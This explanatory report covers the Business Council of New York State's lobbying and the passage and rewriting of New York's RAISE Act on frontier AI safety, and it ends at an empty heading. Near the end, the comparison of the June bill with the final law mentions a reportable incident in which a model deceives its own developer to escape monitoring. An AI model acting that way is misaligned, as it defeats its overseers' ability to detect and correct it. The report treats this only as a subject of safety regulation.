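# The Business Council of New York State and its opposition to New York's AI bills

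## What the Business Council is and how it lobbies in Albany

The Business Council of New York State, Inc. is an employers' lobby based in Albany, the state capital. Its members are companies, local chambers of commerce and trade associations, and its annual report, *The Voice for New York State Business* (2026), puts their number at more than 3,300. Six staff lobbyists press the legislature, the governor and state agencies on taxes, labor law, energy, insurance and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. The Business Council of Westchester, which published arguments against the RAISE Act (New York's 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced AI models), is a separate organization for one suburban county.

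### From a 1914 meeting to today's membership

The Business Council dates itself to 1914, counting a predecessor that became known as Associated Industries. *Associated Industries of New York State* (2021), a guide to that group's papers by the M.E. Grenander Department of Special Collections & Archives at the University at Albany, describes a two-day meeting in Buffalo in March 1914. Twenty-seven men from various businesses discussed the state's new labor laws and founded an association to fight bills that would hurt them. In 1915 it merged with the New York State Manufacturers' Association, although members had worried that the other group's reputation as "unfriendly to labor" would harm them. Associated Industries joined with the Empire State Chamber of Commerce in 1980 to form the present Business Council. Workers' compensation was among the founders' first concerns and is still on the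 Council's agenda.

Heather Mulligan, who appears in older documents as Heather Briccetti, has been the Business Council's president since 2012. According to its *About The Business Council*, she previously worked for the majorities in both houses of the legislature and as a lobbyist at a private firm. The first president, Raymond Schuler, was a former state transportation commissioner, and the second, Daniel Walsh, was a former majority leader of the Assembly. Kenneth Adams is the only one of the four presidents who came from a chamber of commerce.

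The Business Council has a research affiliate, the Public Policy Institute, which dates from 1981 and, as a charity, may not lobby. In 2025 the institute released a report on the state's business climate. The report drew on a survey of more than 550 business leaders, only 21% of whom thought New York was on the right track, according to Cepin's *New Report Echoes BCW's Legislative Priorities to Improve New York's Business Climate*. The article appeared on the site of the Westchester group, which had helped with the project. The Business Council, which may lobby, then took the report's recommendations to legislators. One was to use Empire AI, the state-backed computing consortium, to search New York's laws and regulations for duplication and contradiction.

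The Business Council claimed more than 2,300 members in its centenary announcement, *The Business Council celebrates 100 years of Business in New York* (2014), and again in its May 2019 testimony, *The New York Health Act* (Briccetti, 2019). In September 2023 it reported nearly 2,300 private employers (Business Council of New York State, 2023), and five months later it claimed more than 3,000 members in a brochure (Business Council of New York State, 2024). Recruitment does not explain the increase. In 2023, 79 businesses joined as policy members, who pay dues for advocacy, followed by 73 in 2024 and 62 in 2025. The Council also gave the same number of New Yorkers employed by its members, 1.2 million, in the 2024 brochure and the 2026 report. The most likely explanation is that the Council changed whom it counts, since the newer figure includes chambers and associations as well as employers,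 but this is a guess.

### Who pays, and how much goes on lobbying

About three-quarters of the Business Council's members are small businesses, but most new dues come from large ones. Annual dues run from $385 to $100,000. The Council's *The Voice for New York State Business* (2025) reports that 25 new "Major Members" accounted for nearly $372,500 of roughly $494,000 in new dues in 2024. About two-thirds of all members also buy group insurance through the organization, so some may have joined for the dental and disability coverage and have no strong view on any bill. Total revenue in 2023 was $7.57 million, according to tax filings compiled in *Business Council of New York State* by Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits.

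Only part of that is spent on lobbying as the state defines it. The Business Council reported $891,538 for 2022, according to *The Anti-Electrification Force* (Bitar and Galbraith, 2023). Bitar and Galbraith write for LittleSis, a watchdog hostile to the Business Council's work on climate bills, but they took the figure from the records of the state's ethics and lobbying commission. The figure covers all issues that year, and the filings list two outside firms, Yoswein New York and Gibson Dunn, alongside the Business Council's own lobbyists.

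The Business Council spent at most about $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, under half of one percent of the state's lobbying money. City & State New York's *NY lobbyists raked in a record $384.8 million last year* (2026) ranked the ten clients who spent the most on lobbying state and city governments. The Business Council was not among them, and the tenth, a real estate developer, spent $1.8 million. The Business Council also gives to candidates. By Bitar and Galbraith's count, it gave about $418,000 from 2016 through 2022, including $82,000 to the Senate Republicans' campaign committee and $17,000 to Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor.

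It is harder to establish whether AI developers belong to the Business Council. An undated page, *What is the Business Council?*, lists IBM, which builds its own AI models, as a member. IBM's chief executive, Frank Cary, was the first chairman of the Business Council's board, and another IBM executive later co-chaired it. There is little public evidence on whether the companies best known for frontier models (the most advanced ones), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are members. The annual reports give the size of the board (57 directors and ten officers in the latest) but name only its chair, an executive of Madison Square Garden Entertainment. Four directors whom the Business Council announced in February 2023 included executives of the health insurers Highmark and UnitedHealthcare. A separate Business Council list of four directors included people from a dairy cooperative and a consulting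 firm, but nobody from an AI developer.

The Business Council of New York State's *2025 Legislative Agenda* (2025) contains one small sign of a connection to Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. The item supporting rules for self-driving cars ends with what looks like a leftover staff note: "Waymo is pushing." The note is evidence that Waymo wanted something from Albany, and perhaps that the Council's staff were listening, but not that Waymo pays the Council dues.

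### Memos, polls and a seven-figure campaign

The Business Council routinely publishes memos in opposition, short papers in which it identifies a bill by number and sponsor and tells legislators why it wants the bill stopped. Its staff also testify at hearings. In 2019 Briccetti told two health committees that a single-payer insurance bill would cost about $250 billion a year, almost one and a half times the state budget, and could eliminate 150,000 jobs. Both figures came from outside studies.

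The Business Council of New York State does much of its lobbying with other groups. Its *Resource Links* page has a menu entry for coalitions and sign-on letters, and its staff worked with an informal coalition of more than 100 businesses and business groups on a packaging and recycling bill. LittleSis' *Fueling Obstruction* lists the Business Council among the backers of New Yorkers for Affordable Energy, which LittleSis regards as a fake grassroots group because fossil fuel executives founded it. After a law passes, the New York Business Defense Fund, the legal arm of the Public Policy Institute, can challenge it in court.

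The Business Council also uses polls to lobby. In October 2026 it published one on the One Fair Price Act, a state pricing bill. Support fell by 37 points after the pollsters told voters that the bill would take away their discounts. The result is useful for finding out which argument works, but it is weaker evidence of what voters think of the bill, because the drop depends on their accepting the Business Council's account of what the bill would do.

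The Business Council pays for full campaigns on a few bills. In April 2025 it committed a "seven-figure" sum to defeating the 21st Century Antitrust Act, according to PYMNTS's *Proposed Antitrust Law Could Cost NY Billions, Says Business Council* (2025), which cited the Albany *Times Union*. Even $1 million would be more than all the lobbying spending the Business Council reported for 2022. The bill, by Senator Michael Gianaris and Assemblyman Jeffrey Dinowitz, would have made antitrust cases easier to bring and allowed class actions. The Business Council objected in particular to its "abuse of dominant position" standard, which is used in European competition law and can cover a powerful company's conduct where American law would require proof of monopolization.

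The Business Council led its campaign with a warning of economic damage, estimated at $20 billion in lost output and 58,000 lost jobs in the first year, and $281 billion and nearly 600,000 jobs over a decade. The first-year figures came from a 2023 study by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, which are among the most likely targets of a tougher antitrust law. The association's interest in the outcome doesn't make its estimate wrong, but the Business Council presented the estimate as a warning on behalf of employers in healthcare, retail and finance. The Business Council also argued that the enforcement standard was vague and untested, so companies could not know in advance what the law would forbid.

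The bill did not pass in 2025, but it is difficult to say how much the money had to do with that. An earlier version passed the Senate in 2023 and stalled in the Assembly, well before the 2025 campaign, though the Business Council takes credit for that too. The same standard could still be enacted, and the Business Council of New York State's *2026 Legislative Agenda* (2026) opposes it again.

### How a bill becomes law, and the second chance

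A major bill in New York usually starts as two matching bills, one in the Senate with an S number and one in the Assembly with an A number. Each goes to a committee, and many bills never leave it. Sponsors amend the text to meet objections, and each amended version, or print, gets a new letter, so S.6953 becomes S.6953-A, then S.6953-B. A memo in opposition is most useful to legislators at this stage, because the wording can still change. Both houses must then pass the same text. A bill that does not pass in the first year of a two-year session carries over to the second, as the antitrust bill did.

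After both houses pass a bill, the legislature still has to deliver it to the governor. It sends bills over in batches during the rest of the year, so a bill passed in June may not reach her desk until December. The two houses passed 856 bills in the 2025 session, including the RAISE Act, according to Cozen O'Connor's *NYS Legislative Session Concludes 2025* (2025). Once a bill arrives, the governor ordinarily has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If she does neither, it becomes law without her signature. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto. Cozen O'Connor, a law firm with a lobbying arm, thought an override unlikely in 2025 because the Senate's majority had fallen below two-thirds.

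The governor can also bargain by having her staff tell a bill's sponsors that she will sign it only if the legislature agrees to change it. Once the two sides settle on new wording, she signs the bill as it passed, and the legislature passes a second bill to amend it, usually early in the next session. The second bill is called a chapter amendment because New York numbers each year's laws as chapters. The version that legislators voted for in June may therefore never take effect.

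This arrangement suits a lobby that has just lost in the legislature. It has months to make its case again, and it now has to persuade the governor instead of holding off majorities among 213 legislators. It can win changes without convincing her that the bill is bad, as long as her staff think some of its objections are reasonable, because a sponsor who cannot override a veto may have to choose between a narrower law and none. The bargaining takes place in private. Supporters of the bill can lobby the governor too, but by then they are mostly defending the text the legislature has already passed.

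The Business Council regularly seeks vetoes from the governor. Its 2025 agenda lists a ban on noncompete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a competitor, as a bill it "defeated" in 2023 through the governor's veto. In 2024 Hochul vetoed a bill expanding the right to sue over wrongful deaths, and the legislature passed another in 2025, which she also vetoed. In its latest annual report the Business Council says it "secured" more than a dozen vetoes in 2025. That word may somewhat overstate its influence, since a veto shows only that the governor agreed with it, and she may have had her own reasons or heard the same objections from insurers, hospitals or her own agencies. Still, the report gives vetoes their own section, which suggests that the organization expects to win at this stage.

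Some AI bills were at this same stage in the fall of 2026. In October, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez wrote in *New York still needs more AI regulation* (Gonzalez 2026) that bills on AI chatbots and data centers had passed and were waiting for Hochul's signature, and she urged Hochul to sign them. A month later, the Business Council's home page listed a recent memo on an omnibus data center bill that Gonzalez sponsors.

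### AI reaches the agenda

AI was a late addition to the Business Council's stated priorities. Its January 2025 agenda has no item on AI; the closest are a line on self-driving cars and a call for a privacy law like Connecticut's. At the end of that year, it was promoting AI as a tool for deregulation, one of its older causes. Bloomberg Government's *NY Business Group Pushing AI Effort To Scrub Old Regulatory Laws* (2025) reported that it backed an AI-assisted search for outdated laws that the legislature could repeal. Mulligan said the aim was to "get rid of the junk." Assemblyman Alex Bores, who also sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly, agreed to carry the legislation.

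The 2026 agenda has a new heading, Technology, under which the Business Council promises general support for the state's "innovation economy" and requests a privacy law modeled on those of Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey or Virginia. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear even there, so the agenda is a poor guide to the staff's work, which that year included memos against several AI bills. The Business Council's April roster, *The Business Council Government Affairs Team* (2026), lists AI as one of five subjects assigned to Chelsea Lemon, a senior director, along with antitrust, banking, consumer affairs and telecommunications. On October 29, 2026, the Business Council announced that it had hired another senior director, Will Williams, to lead its advocacy on AI and technology, consumer affairs and financial services.

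## The RAISE Act and the business case against it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblyman Alex Bores, on June 12, 2025. The vote was 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate, according to *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a clause-by-clause reading by Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and supported the bill. Technology groups and investors fought the bill for seven months, first in the legislature and then by asking Governor Hochul to veto it. There is no public sign that the Business Council joined them.

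### What the legislature passed

The final text, print B of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), put duties only on "large developers." These were companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. A frontier model was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations) and cost more than $100 million in computing. A smaller model also counted if a company spent more than $5 million on computing to distill it from a frontier model, which means using the larger model or its output to train the smaller one to have similar abilities. These sums covered only the final training run, not salaries or failed experiments. Universities were exempt for academic research.

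The bill covered "critical harm," which it defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a sufficiently serious crime if a person did it. If another person's act came between the model and the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the act was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented the act.

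Before releasing a frontier model, or using one itself, a large developer had to adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections, cybersecurity and tests for misuse or loss of control, and name the senior staff responsible. The developer had to publish the protocol with redactions, show state officials a fuller copy on request, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if the incident was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The strictest clause barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

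Only the attorney general could sue under the RAISE Act, which gave individuals no private right of action. The attorney general could act before anyone had been harmed. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one.

This was the third version of the bill. The New York State Senate published the first on March 27. The sponsors amended it on June 3 and again on June 9, three days before the vote, according to Plural Policy's bill-tracking record, *S 6953* (2025). Several of the opponents' objections apply to some versions but not others.

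| | First print (March 27) | Print A (June 3) | Print B (June 9, passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audit | Required | Required | Dropped |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of the computing cost of the developer's frontier models | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million |
| Distilled models | Count at any cost | Count at any cost | Count above $5 million |
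| When a developer answers for someone else's misuse | It made the harm substantially easier or more likely | Same as first print | It was a substantial factor in a foreseeable, preventable act |
| Protection for employees who report risks | Included | Included | Dropped |
| Territorial limit | None | Models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as print A |

### The Business Council's own part

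There is no known memo, letter or testimony by the Business Council on the RAISE Act, but its lobbyists could still have raised the bill in meetings or written to the governor privately. Its state lobbying filings for 2025 and the bill jacket (the governor's file of letters and memos on a bill) are the records most likely to show whether they did.

The Business Council publicly asked Hochul to veto other bills. In July 2025 it signed *Business Community Sign On Letter Veto Request S8432 A8662 Beneficial Ownership* (2025), a letter about the disclosure of who owns companies, from the Business Council of Westchester, a separate organization that also signed. On December 17, two days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the Business Council's president published an op-ed against another technology bill, *Reject N.Y. Health Information Privacy Act* (Mulligan, 2025), which said the Business Council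 had joined more than 50 organizations in seeking a veto. Nine days later, Bloomberg Government reported the Business Council's alliance with Bores on clearing out old laws, so it was still willing to work with the RAISE Act's sponsor, whatever it thought of the bill.

The Business Council's membership may explain its silence, though this is a guess. Most members are small businesses, which would not spend $100 million on training AI. IBM, which builds models and which the Business Council has listed as a member, also belongs to the AI Alliance, which opposed the bill. The AI Alliance's arguments are not evidence of what the Business Council thought.

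### Who opposed the bill, and what they spent

On May 12, 2025, eight organizations and one individual, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, made the first joint attack on the RAISE Act in a letter to legislative leaders, R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The signers included free-market think tanks and technology trade groups such as NetChoice and Chamber of Progress. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose study the Business Council used in its antitrust campaign, also signed the letter, but the Business Council did not.

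Investors followed with a letter on May 29, which Empire Report printed in *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). About 30 people signed it, ten of them from Union Square Ventures. The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) is dated June 9, and the AI Alliance (2025), which speaks for developers of open-source AI, followed with a letter dated June 10. City & State (2025) described the lobbying in those last days as intense. But the San Francisco Public Press reported that 73 of the 79 letters submitted to legislators supported the bill.

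After the vote, the opponents appealed to the governor. NetChoice asked for a veto on June 17 in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025). A day later Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, said the RAISE Act and other bills would burden startups and slow the use of AI in finance, advertising and medicine.

The Business Council of Westchester joined in that summer with an op-ed by its chief executive, Ravitz, titled *As Westchester Embraces AI, RAISE Act Threatens to Hold Us Back*. Ravitz wrote on behalf of more than 1,000 members, among them dental offices and public relations firms that use AI. The op-ed warned of lawsuits over "ill-defined misuses" and a "climate of legal uncertainty," phrases that appear almost word for word in NetChoice's letter and that Ravitz may have borrowed. None of the local firms in the op-ed would have had duties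 under the bill, and only the attorney general could have sued under it.

The biggest known spender on the RAISE Act itself was the American Innovators Network, a lobby group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* (October 2025) found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and had spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Google had shown its RAISE Act ads more than 6 million times. One contract was for "hyperlocal activation services," which meant recruiting local people, running petitions and posting on social media. The network also sent New Yorkers text messages, according to The American Prospect. Gounardes told the Public Press that the messages made it sound as if the bill would "destroy rainbows,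 and cookies and chocolate."

These sums are smaller than the seven-figure budget that the Business Council set aside that year to fight the antitrust bill, but they exclude what the large companies spent on their own lobbyists. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York spending on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president and others, targeted Bores when he ran for Congress. Both sides raised money for Hochul's re-election campaign. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser in October that brought in nearly $250,000. Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, and Ron Conway, who had signed the investors' letter, helped the governor raise money in San Francisco, according to *New York Times* reporting cited by the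 Public Press.

Some accounts also list universities as opponents, with little evidence. The claim goes back to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), a Verge article about advertisements that the AI Alliance began running on November 23. The group spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on the ads, which may have reached more than 2 million people. Its members include New York University, Cornell and other universities, alongside Meta and IBM. Field asked the universities whether they knew of the campaign. Only Northeastern replied, and it gave no comment by publication. Membership is the universities' only connection to the ads, and nothing in Field's article indicates that any of them approved or paid for the campaign.

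### Objections to audits and fines that the sponsors had already removed

Three of the five opposition letters criticized the yearly audit. A large developer would have needed an outside auditor as soon as the law took effect, 90 days after signing. The Consumer Technology Association argued that an adequate auditing industry did not yet exist and that there was no agreement on what standards auditors should apply. The investors added that a shortage would delay new models and give power to "an emerging and unproven auditing industry." This practical objection was reasonable, but it supports a later start date at least as well as it supports having no audits.

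The sponsors dropped the audit requirement on June 9, the date of the association's memo on print A. Using that memo against the bill that passed therefore means attacking a requirement the bill didn't contain. The American Innovators Network's campaign page, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, made this mistake when it urged a veto of the passed bill and warned that compliance could require "external review." StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (November 2026) reports that a proposed sequel would require independent, state-licensed audits, which has revived the dispute.

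The May letter also objected that the bill tied fines to computing costs and headcount, and so punished companies for investing in research. The first print did set fines as percentages of computing costs, which print A replaced with fixed sums. The letter was wrong about headcount, because the per-employee fine applied only to workers whom a company had silenced or punished for reporting a risk. The letter also suggested that a developer might need approval before releasing a model, but none of the three prints required it.

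It is not clear how much the letters influenced the changes. Bores told Transformer that he had sent drafts to the leading AI companies well before introducing the bill, and that some had replied with "very substantive engagement." Those exchanges may have shaped the amendments as much as the public opposition did.

### Responsibility for misuse, and vague terms

NetChoice's central argument was that liability should fall on the person who misuses a model rather than on its developer. It said that people can use a general-purpose model in countless ways, which developers cannot foresee or control. It also said that the law does not usually punish toolmakers for their customers' crimes. Hedger's examples were a carmaker whose customer speeds and a software company whose customer writes a fraudulent letter in its word processor.

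The comparison with cars supports NetChoice less than it seems to. A carmaker doesn't pay for a customer's speeding, but it must meet safety standards before it sells the car, and the RAISE Act mostly resembled those standards. It fined developers for failing to prepare, to report, or to hold back a dangerous model, and it gave victims no new right to compensation. Bores defended it on these grounds, telling Transformer that companies under pressure from investors and profit targets have strong incentives to cut corners and that government should set "a basic floor of safety." He thought the companies had already broken the spirit of their 2023 promises to the White House.

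Part of the objection still holds. A developer had to guard against critical harm, including harm that other people might do with its model, so it had to predict misuse to some extent. In May, opponents could point to a loose test that held a developer responsible if it had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely." By the time NetChoice wrote to Hochul, the test was much narrower, and a developer was not responsible for misuse it could not have foreseen.

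The AI Alliance replied, in effect, that foreseeability was also untested in this field, and the opponents had a stronger argument here. Fines of up to $30 million depended on phrases such as "unreasonable risk" and "appropriately reduce." The Consumer Technology Association made the same complaint about the definition of a safety incident, which could include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user." That could describe many events as more models work as agents, although a developer had to report only those that were evidence of greater risk.

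The sponsors answered the complaint about unworkable rules by pointing to Europe. In *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, Gounardes (2025) and Bores noted that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had volunteered to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI. If they could do that, the sponsors argued, they could comply with the RAISE Act. This is good evidence that companies can write safety protocols and run the tests, but weaker evidence that they could know in advance what a New York court would call unreasonable. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable," and that many laws have this problem. Mowshowitz thought the loose wording mostly helped the companies, since it left them free to decide how to reduce the risk.

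NetChoice also argued that making a company describe how it would reduce the risk of critical harm forces it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. It relied on a 2024 ruling in its own case against a California law, in which a federal appeals court objected to making businesses give opinions on the potential harms of their websites. That court's rulings do not bind the federal courts in New York, so the question was unsettled.

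### Startups and open models

The American Innovators Network told voters that "every startup will eventually be covered," reasoning that the $100 million threshold counted a company's spending over its entire life, including research. But only spending on frontier models counts toward the total. A startup that spends $10 million on computing each year to train a new model will have spent $200 million after 20 years, and it still won't be a large developer, because each model costs far less than $100 million and so isn't a frontier model.

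Distillation changes this less than the network implied. If the startup spends its $10 million distilling a frontier model, the result counts as a frontier model because it cost more than $5 million. But the duties apply only to large developers, and the startup would have to make eleven such models before its total spending passed $100 million. It could also become a large developer by buying the full rights to someone else's frontier model, but few companies of its size could afford that.

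So the claim was false for nearly every startup. Mowshowitz also dismissed Chamber of Progress's description of the bill as "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups," writing that none of the 9,000 would have to do anything. But a startup with enormous funding could fall under the bill. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, which had no revenue but was thought to be training very large models.

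The AI Alliance's argument was better because it did not depend on the bill covering startups directly. Many startups build their products on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers can't control what people do with these models after releasing them, so a law that holds developers responsible for misuse makes open release risky. They may stop releasing open models or forbid New Yorkers to use them. Startups would then have to pay for a closed model or use a worse one.

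How likely the RAISE Act was to block open models depended on how dangerous the models were. The bill did not ban open release, and a developer could still publish its model if tests found no unreasonable risk. But those tests had to cover whether someone could modify the model, and an open model whose safeguards were easy to remove might fail them. The bill was meant to block release if a model really could help someone make a biological weapon. The AI Alliance called the result a likely "de facto ban" on large open models without showing that such models would fail the test. Gounardes and Bores did not mention open models in their August statement.

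The AI Alliance also criticized the threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing, so a dangerous model might soon fall below it. The criticism is fair, but it implies that the bill covered too few models, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill would stifle the industry.

### One state's law and the threat to leave

The opponents argued that AI should be left to Washington because developers offer the same model across the country and can't easily build a separate one for each state. In their view, a strict law in one large state therefore sets the rules for everyone, and several such laws may contradict each other. The May signatories said New York would become a "de facto national regulator," even for companies with no direct business ties to the state. Print A addressed the concern about those companies by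 limiting the bill to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The bill could still set rules for the whole country, since a developer with one model would probably write one protocol for all its customers.

The sponsors did not really dispute this. Bores told Transformer that a federal law would be best but that "the optimal version is one that exists," and Gounardes said that Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag." Congress was then considering whether to block state AI laws, as Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Without a federal law, a veto in favor of national rules would have left New York with no rules of this kind. The risk of contradictory state laws was more serious and gave Hochul a reason to bring the act closer to SB 53, California's law on the same subject, when she negotiated over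 it that December.

The investors, the AI Alliance, the American Innovators Network and the Business Council of Westchester all predicted that the bill would drive developers out of New York. But if the law applies to any model that operates in New York, a company could not avoid it by moving its offices to New Jersey. It would have to withdraw its model from New York and give up its customers there. The May signatories came closer to describing this when they warned that companies might hesitate to deploy advanced AI tools in New York.

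Whether a company would leave depends on the cost of staying, and none of the five letters gave an estimate. The AI Alliance's ads mentioned 400,000 high-tech jobs, but that was the size of the whole sector, not a forecast of losses. The maximum fine for a first violation was a tenth of the minimum a company had to spend on computing to count as a large developer. The American Innovators Network weakened the case further by arguing that many developers already followed their own safety protocols, which the act would duplicate. If so, those developers were already paying most of the cost of complying.

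## How the RAISE Act became law in a narrower form

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to replace nearly all of its text. The replacement follows SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The new text still requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of those in the June bill.

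### Six months between passage and signature

The bill passed both houses on June 12 but did not reach Hochul until December 9, according to Plural Policy. New York's constitution sets no deadline for sending a bill to the governor. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* explains that when the Senate passes a bill first, as it did here, the sponsor can ask to hold it back. The delay gave Hochul a law on the same subject to copy from, because California enacted SB 53 on September 29.

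Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, which relied on people who had reviewed Hochul's draft, reported that it struck out the text of the RAISE Act and substituted text nearly identical to California's SB 53. Hochul sent the draft to the legislature the day she received the bill, which also started her ten-day period to act on it. AI companies and startups had been asking for a bill closer to California's. That same week, Leading the Future, the industry-funded political committee, began running advertisements in the congressional district where Bores was running, saying that the act would "crush jobs."

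On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard." Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists arguments the agencies might use, including that a state law interferes with interstate commerce or forces companies to speak. The firm also thought the federal government might withhold money from states that kept such laws.

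Hochul treated her draft as a best offer and the sponsors would not accept it, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislative leaders then won back several points. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days allowed by SB 53 and Hochul's draft. They would have to report when they reasonably believed that an incident had happened. Safety plans would have to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each risk, instead of how it "approaches" them, as the draft had asked. A new state office would oversee the law. The leaders could not restore the release ban or the rule that tied coverage to spending on computing.

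Hochul signed the June text with one day left, and an accompanying memo recorded the agreement to change it. Legislators introduced the chapter amendment on January 6, 2026, the second chamber passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The June text was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after the first signing. The stricter law therefore seems to have been in force on paper for eight days, though there is no sign that anyone tried to enforce it.

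### The June bill and the final law

The amendment, which the New York State Senate publishes as A.9449, repeals the June text and puts a new article in its place.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before |
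| What counts as a frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Harm the law is meant to prevent | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
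| Duties before release | Adopt and publish a safety protocol, test the model and keep the records | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model with a summary of its risk assessments |
| Release ban | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
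| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| State oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers; the attorney general sues |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 |

The sponsors kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, but developers will have less to report. Under the June bill, the theft of a model's weights counted as an incident if it was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Under the final law, theft of the weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, by which time a warning may be of little use. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring. The developer must report this even if no one has been hurt, provided the deception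 shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The revenue test also leaves a gap for companies that spend heavily but earn little. Safe Superintelligence, which had no revenue, could have fallen under the June bill because of its spending. The final law would treat a company like that as an ordinary frontier developer if its model passed 10^26 operations. It would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but not write a safety framework. The attorney general could not fine it under the act for failing to report, because the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Route Fifty noted that the revenue test favors Chinese companies, which generally have lower revenues.

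The final law is stricter in other respects. It roughly halves the death toll that defines a catastrophe. Large developers must send the new office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another schedule agreed with the office. They must also register with the office every two years, name their major owners and pay a share of its costs. A company that fails to register can be fined $1,000 a day. The registration rule is closer to the state approval that opponents had warned of in May 2025 than anything in the three prints of the original bill, although the law does not explicitly allow the office to refuse a company that files and pays.

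Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country." Lawyers writing in the New York Law Journal (2025) thought it went no further in substance than SB 53. New York's law is arguably stronger on reporting deadlines, registration and fines for repeat violations, but it lacks SB 53's protections for whistleblowers. The law's strength will depend largely on the new office, which can write rules and may add reporting requirements.

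### Which objections the rewrite met

The rewrite fully met the objection that developers would have to answer for other people's misuse, and it gave NetChoice most of what it wanted short of a veto. The attorney general can fine a large developer for failing to publish or file a document, misleading the public, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework, but not for releasing a model that someone else uses to do harm. The law also lets a developer argue that another person was responsible.

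The same change removed the basis for the AI Alliance's warning of a "de facto ban" on open models, since the act no longer contains a safety test that an open model could fail. Hochul's memo added that a developer could explain the limits of what it knew when reporting an incident with a model that an outsider had modified.

The final law partly addressed the complaint about vague terms. It dropped the term "unreasonable risk," and companies now write most of the standards that the state will hold them to. A company can limit its obligations by promising little in its framework, although the requirement for detail restricts how far it can go. Some wording is still vague. For example, a developer must decide when it has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

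Companies that wanted the same rules in every state also got only part of what they asked for. New York now uses California's thresholds and much of its wording, so a developer can probably write one framework for both states, but it will need a separate process for New York's shorter deadline, registration and fees. Wiley called the law "another unique state standard." It also does not satisfy opponents who wanted the states to leave AI regulation to Congress.

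NetChoice's First Amendment objection still stands, and the rewrite may have made it more important. The June bill could stop a release, so it regulated conduct as well as disclosure. Most of the remaining provisions require companies to publish or report information, and a court would examine that kind of duty as compelled speech. The AI Alliance's criticism of the computing threshold also stands, and the problem is, if anything, worse because the final law drops the separate rule for distilled models. A cheap copy of a dangerous model is now covered only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

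The final law also does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026), but the sponsors had already dropped those provisions before the June vote.

### The law since the signing

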